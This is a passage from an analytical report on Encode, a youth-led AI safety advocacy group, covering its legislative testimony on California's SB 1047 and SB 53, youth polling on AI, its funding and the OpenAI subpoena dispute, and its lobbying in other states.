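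Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he wrote that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also objected that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it applied only to large and expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill's supporters saw that limit as a strength. Wiener stressed it at both hearings to reassure start-ups, as did Encode in its written testimony, but Revanur never mentioned it in her speeches. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, and Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year.

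## Whether young witnesses are credible, and why Encode turned to staff

The opponents of SB 1047 never suggested that Revanur was too young to be worth hearing, but a legislator could reasonably ask whom a young witness speaks for, how much she knows, who funds her organisation, and whether anyone has given her real influence or only a chance to speak. Revanur now accepts much of the doubt about whom young witnesses speak for, and it is one of her reasons for changing how Encode works.

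### Speaking for a generation

In 2024 Revanur told two committees what her generation was about to inherit, and promised its thanks if they acted. Her generation was not especially worried at the time. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage of American adults in each age group who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

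| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

In 2024, adults under 30 were the age group least concerned about AI, although those who were mainly concerned still outnumbered those who were mainly excited by two to one. By June 2026, a majority of adults under 30 were mainly concerned, according to a Pew survey of 3,488 adults. Revanur was concerned before many people her age were.

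A poll from the same month suggests the opposite. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found concern among 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 and 73 per cent of those 65 and older, the widest demographic gap in the study. The poll covered only 1,007 likely voters, so its youngest group must be fairly small, and its age bands differ from Pew's. Still, a legislator who wanted to contradict a young witness could cite the poll.

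Worrying about AI is also different from wanting a law. In a Vanderbilt University poll, 56 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 favoured regulating AI, as did 58 per cent of those 65 and older (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). In a Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than the oldest voters to want AI developed slowly (Balara, 2025). A young witness can therefore say that most people her age are uneasy about AI and that a modest majority want rules. But these age breakdowns do not cover outside audits or the catastrophes that SB 1047 was written to prevent.

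Many young people have more immediate worries. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 44 per cent expected AI to take away more opportunities than it created for them, and 14 per cent expected the opposite. The pessimists made up 52 per cent of young Democrats but 37 per cent of young Republicans. The poll covered 2,040 people aged 18 to 29, and 59 per cent of them saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, according to Government Technology's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?*

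Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that 49 per cent of people aged 14 to 29 felt curious about AI, 42 per cent anxious, 31 per cent angry and 22 per cent excited. Someone who testifies for "young people" is speaking both for those who never use AI, 59 per cent of whom felt angry about it, and for those who use it every day, 18 per cent of whom did.

A student can avoid the problem by claiming to speak only for a chapter, a school or herself, much as the Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist speaks for the chamber's members. Revanur has come to a similar view. She told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that it was "almost impossible" for her to call herself "the voice of the people", because opinions on AI are varied and often half-formed. She added that Encode's old volunteer network had not entitled her to say it either. She does not want to "play up support that might not actually be there".

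### What a witness needs to know

Encode's staff show that young people can have expertise. Nathan Calvin was a 29-year-old lawyer when he spoke publicly about SB 53 in October 2025. Adam Billen, now co-executive director, studied data science, political science and Russian, according to Encode's *Adam Billen*. Neither is a machine-learning researcher, but both have worked on the details of bills, and committees tend to ask about those details.

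In May 2026, Illinois legislators considered SB 315, a bill that would make large AI developers hire outside auditors. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments the following week specified who could serve. At a later House hearing, an opponent objected that the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist", according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"* (2026).

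A student's experience of AI at school would not have helped with either point, because a witness needed to know the text to answer Curran and the auditing business to answer the House opponent. The supporters' most striking evidence also came from documents. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety laws, testified that three leading companies had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. A well-prepared 19-year-old could cite the same evaluations, but her age would not make them stronger evidence.

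### Who pays for Encode

Encode names seven of its funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. It says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. The list omits amounts, dates and the names of the individual donors Encode also mentions.

Without dates for the funding, it is unclear whether the Future of Life Institute was already funding Encode when it supported SB 1047 from the open microphone in April 2024. If it was, the committee heard a witness and her funder as if they were separate supporters. Similarly, in September 2025, a lobbyist for Omidyar Network spoke in support of SB 53 within minutes of Encode's testimony for the bill. InfluenceWatch, a site critical of Encode, identifies Omidyar Network as Encode's main early funder. It is not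 improper for a foundation to support a bill that its grantee also supports, but members counting supporters would want to know about the funding.

Critics on the right call Encode a left-wing group. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) points to money from Omidyar's philanthropies and other liberal donors, to staff who had worked for Democrats, and to Revanur's internship with Cori Bush, then a Democratic member of Congress. Billen replied that Encode is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The article gives him some support, since it is about Encode's work with Republican legislators in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

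In January 2026 Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. Days later, he introduced a bill that Encode supported. This doesn't show that the money bought the bill, since donors naturally prefer candidates who already agree with them. But a Utah committee hearing from an Encode witness of any age would have good reason to ask about the donation.

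OpenAI made a different charge, that a competitor might be behind Encode. Encode had filed a court brief against OpenAI's for-profit plan, backing some of the arguments in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the plan. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home during dinner and served him with OpenAI's subpoena, a legal demand for documents. Encode received one too. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports both sides. Calvin said OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and had demanded all his private communications about SB 53 while the legislature was still debating the bill.

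Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said Encode had chosen to support Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the company's critics of dodging the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

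The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Calvin as saying that Musk does not fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53 and has never spoken to Encode's staff. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October OpenAI had not pursued the matter, according to Goldman. OpenAI published no evidence of a link to Musk beyond the court brief.

OpenAI could fairly ask about Musk, given that brief, but it did not need Calvin's messages about a state bill to find out who funded Encode. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the episode "doesn't seem great". Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the staff had worried that their conversations with legislators would leak. She also said that relations with OpenAI have since improved. Encode had conceded in a statement that the company's concern about collusion was reasonable.

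Encode seems firmly independent of AI companies, but it depends on funders who have their own views about AI. The unpaid student was in a stronger position on funding because nobody could say she was testifying for a salary.

### Tokens and influence

Roger Hart gave the standard account of tokenism in *Children's Participation* (1992), an essay for UNICEF. He ranked young people's involvement in adult projects on a ladder of eight rungs and classed the lowest three, manipulation, decoration and tokenism, as non-participation. He considered a child a token when adults appear to give her a voice but leave her little choice about the subject or how she talks about it.

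Revanur, who founded Encode and helped negotiate its bills, clearly passes that test. It is harder to judge the 20 high-school and college students whom Billen brought to Sacramento in the summer of 2025 to call for AI legislation. Encode has not described how they prepared, so they may have written their own words or worked from a script.

Even a witness who is not a token may change nothing. The effect of testimony is hard to study because every committee member hears the same speech, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. They can, however, run experiments on calls from constituents. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would hear from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, and found that those contacted were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it.

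That is a large effect, but it is more relevant to Encode's old phone banks than to its speeches, and it may not apply well even to the phone banks. A bill against bullying is unlikely to face the kind of lobbying that AI companies can afford. The callers were also the legislators' own constituents, while many of Encode's volunteers were too young to vote.

### From volunteers to staff

Revanur gives mostly practical reasons for the change. She told 80,000 Hours that Encode could get its unpaid high-school and college members to call Congress or turn out in a particular state, but it was "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes". In her account, the results did not justify the work of building the networks. She gave no figures, and the Michigan experiment is a reason not to dismiss organised calls altogether.

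Timing probably mattered too. A bill's author may need a witness at very short notice. SB 53 reached its last committee hearing on Thursday, 11 September 2025, six days after its final amendments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A student with classes can't easily follow a negotiation that moves so fast. Encode had three full-time employees that autumn. Revanur was not among them because, a colleague told Goldman, she was still in college herself.

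Encode now puts much of its effort into coalitions. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Encode led five open letters against the ban in six weeks. Encode (2025) says the letters represented more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. Billen also runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies, who include conservative family groups, children's safety campaigners, and singers and actors worried about imitations of their voices.

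Revanur wants these groups to speak for themselves. She gives the example of mothers whose children died after becoming attached to AI companions. She says Encode can help them be heard without "putting words in their mouth". A Senate subcommittee heard from such witnesses on 16 September 2025, when two mothers and a father testified about chatbots alongside specialists from Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The specialists could add to the parents' accounts of what had happened to their families by saying how common such experiences were and what might prevent them.

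This is a good arrangement for a bill on chatbots, but it leaves out the teenagers who use them. Parents and young people do not always want the same rules. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are less likely than older Americans to support social media* (2026) found weaker support among young adults for policies aimed at minors, such as parental consent for opening an account. Encode does not simply adopt its partners' positions. Revanur says that Calvin checks their child-safety bills for threats to free speech, but a lawyer's review does not replace asking teenagers what they think.

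### Billen's two minutes on SB 53

SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047, required developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protected employee whistleblowers. The most extensive requirements applied to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that trained models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee on 11 September that the penalty would be $1 million per violation. The committee had already passed an earlier version, but the bill returned to it after later amendments.

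Wiener brought two co-sponsors as lead witnesses, Billen and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action. Billen's testimony runs to about 310 words in CalMatters' transcript. He introduced Encode as "youth led" and spent roughly a quarter of his testimony on the 20 students who had come with him to Sacramento a few weeks before. He said they were "true believers" in the technology's potential but saw it following the same path as unregulated social media.

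Billen's claim was more careful than Revanur's, because he spoke for 20 people he had met and legislators could have checked whether the visit took place. But the students were hardly typical. Going by Gallup's figures, only about 36 per cent of young people were excited about AI in 2025, and fewer were hopeful.

The rest of the speech was about the bill. Billen cited a recent letter in which the state's attorney general told a large developer that the industry was not doing enough on safety, and said SB 53 would hold companies to promises they had already made. He explained that the last amendments came out of talks with the governor's office and others, added some duties for smaller developers, and brought the text closer to the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. This was useful to legislators who had watched the governor veto SB 1047. Unlike the first half of the speech, which a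 student volunteer could have delivered, this part needed someone who had followed the negotiations.

No member asked Billen anything or mentioned the students. Diane Dixon, the vice chair, asked whether the bill would stifle innovation, what the worst case was, whether criminals would obey the law, and why the large platforms had taken no position. Joe Patterson asked how the law would apply to developers outside California. Wiener answered all their questions. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, praised the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster that Olle had used her two minutes to promote.

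The committee passed the bill 12–1. Dixon voted for it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, though she had not voted on SB 1047 in the same committee the year before. Wiener's answers may have helped, but the fact that the bill was weaker must have helped too. The Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist kept her objections to a few sentences and thanked Wiener for his work, and a lobbyist for Anthropic spoke in support. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of the month.

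So the members responded no more to a professional witness than they had to Revanur in June 2024. Encode's staff had more influence in the negotiations before the hearing, where Billen had learned about the amendments.

### Other states in 2026

CalMatters' *Adam Billen* lists no other testimony by Billen in California, and Encode seems to have relied less on witnesses as it expanded into other states. Encode says it helped pass Illinois's SB 315 and appeared beside Governor J.B. Pritzker when he signed the bill. But the press accounts of the committee hearings name the Secure AI Project as the safety group that testified, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and don't mention an Encode witness. These accounts don't list everyone who spoke, so Encode may have sent someone.

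In Utah, Billen supported Fiefia's bill, HB 286, in a press statement that again compared AI to social media, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that the White House called the bill "unfixable" and that it stalled before the session closed on 6 March.

Encode had also registered lobbyists in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, according to the Washington Examiner. Encode and the Secure AI Project together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March. In Utah, Encode commissioned a poll that found broad support for the bill, then texted the results to voters and urged them to contact their representatives. A poll is better evidence of public opinion than one student's word, but Encode paid for this one, so legislators would need to see how it had worded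 the questions.
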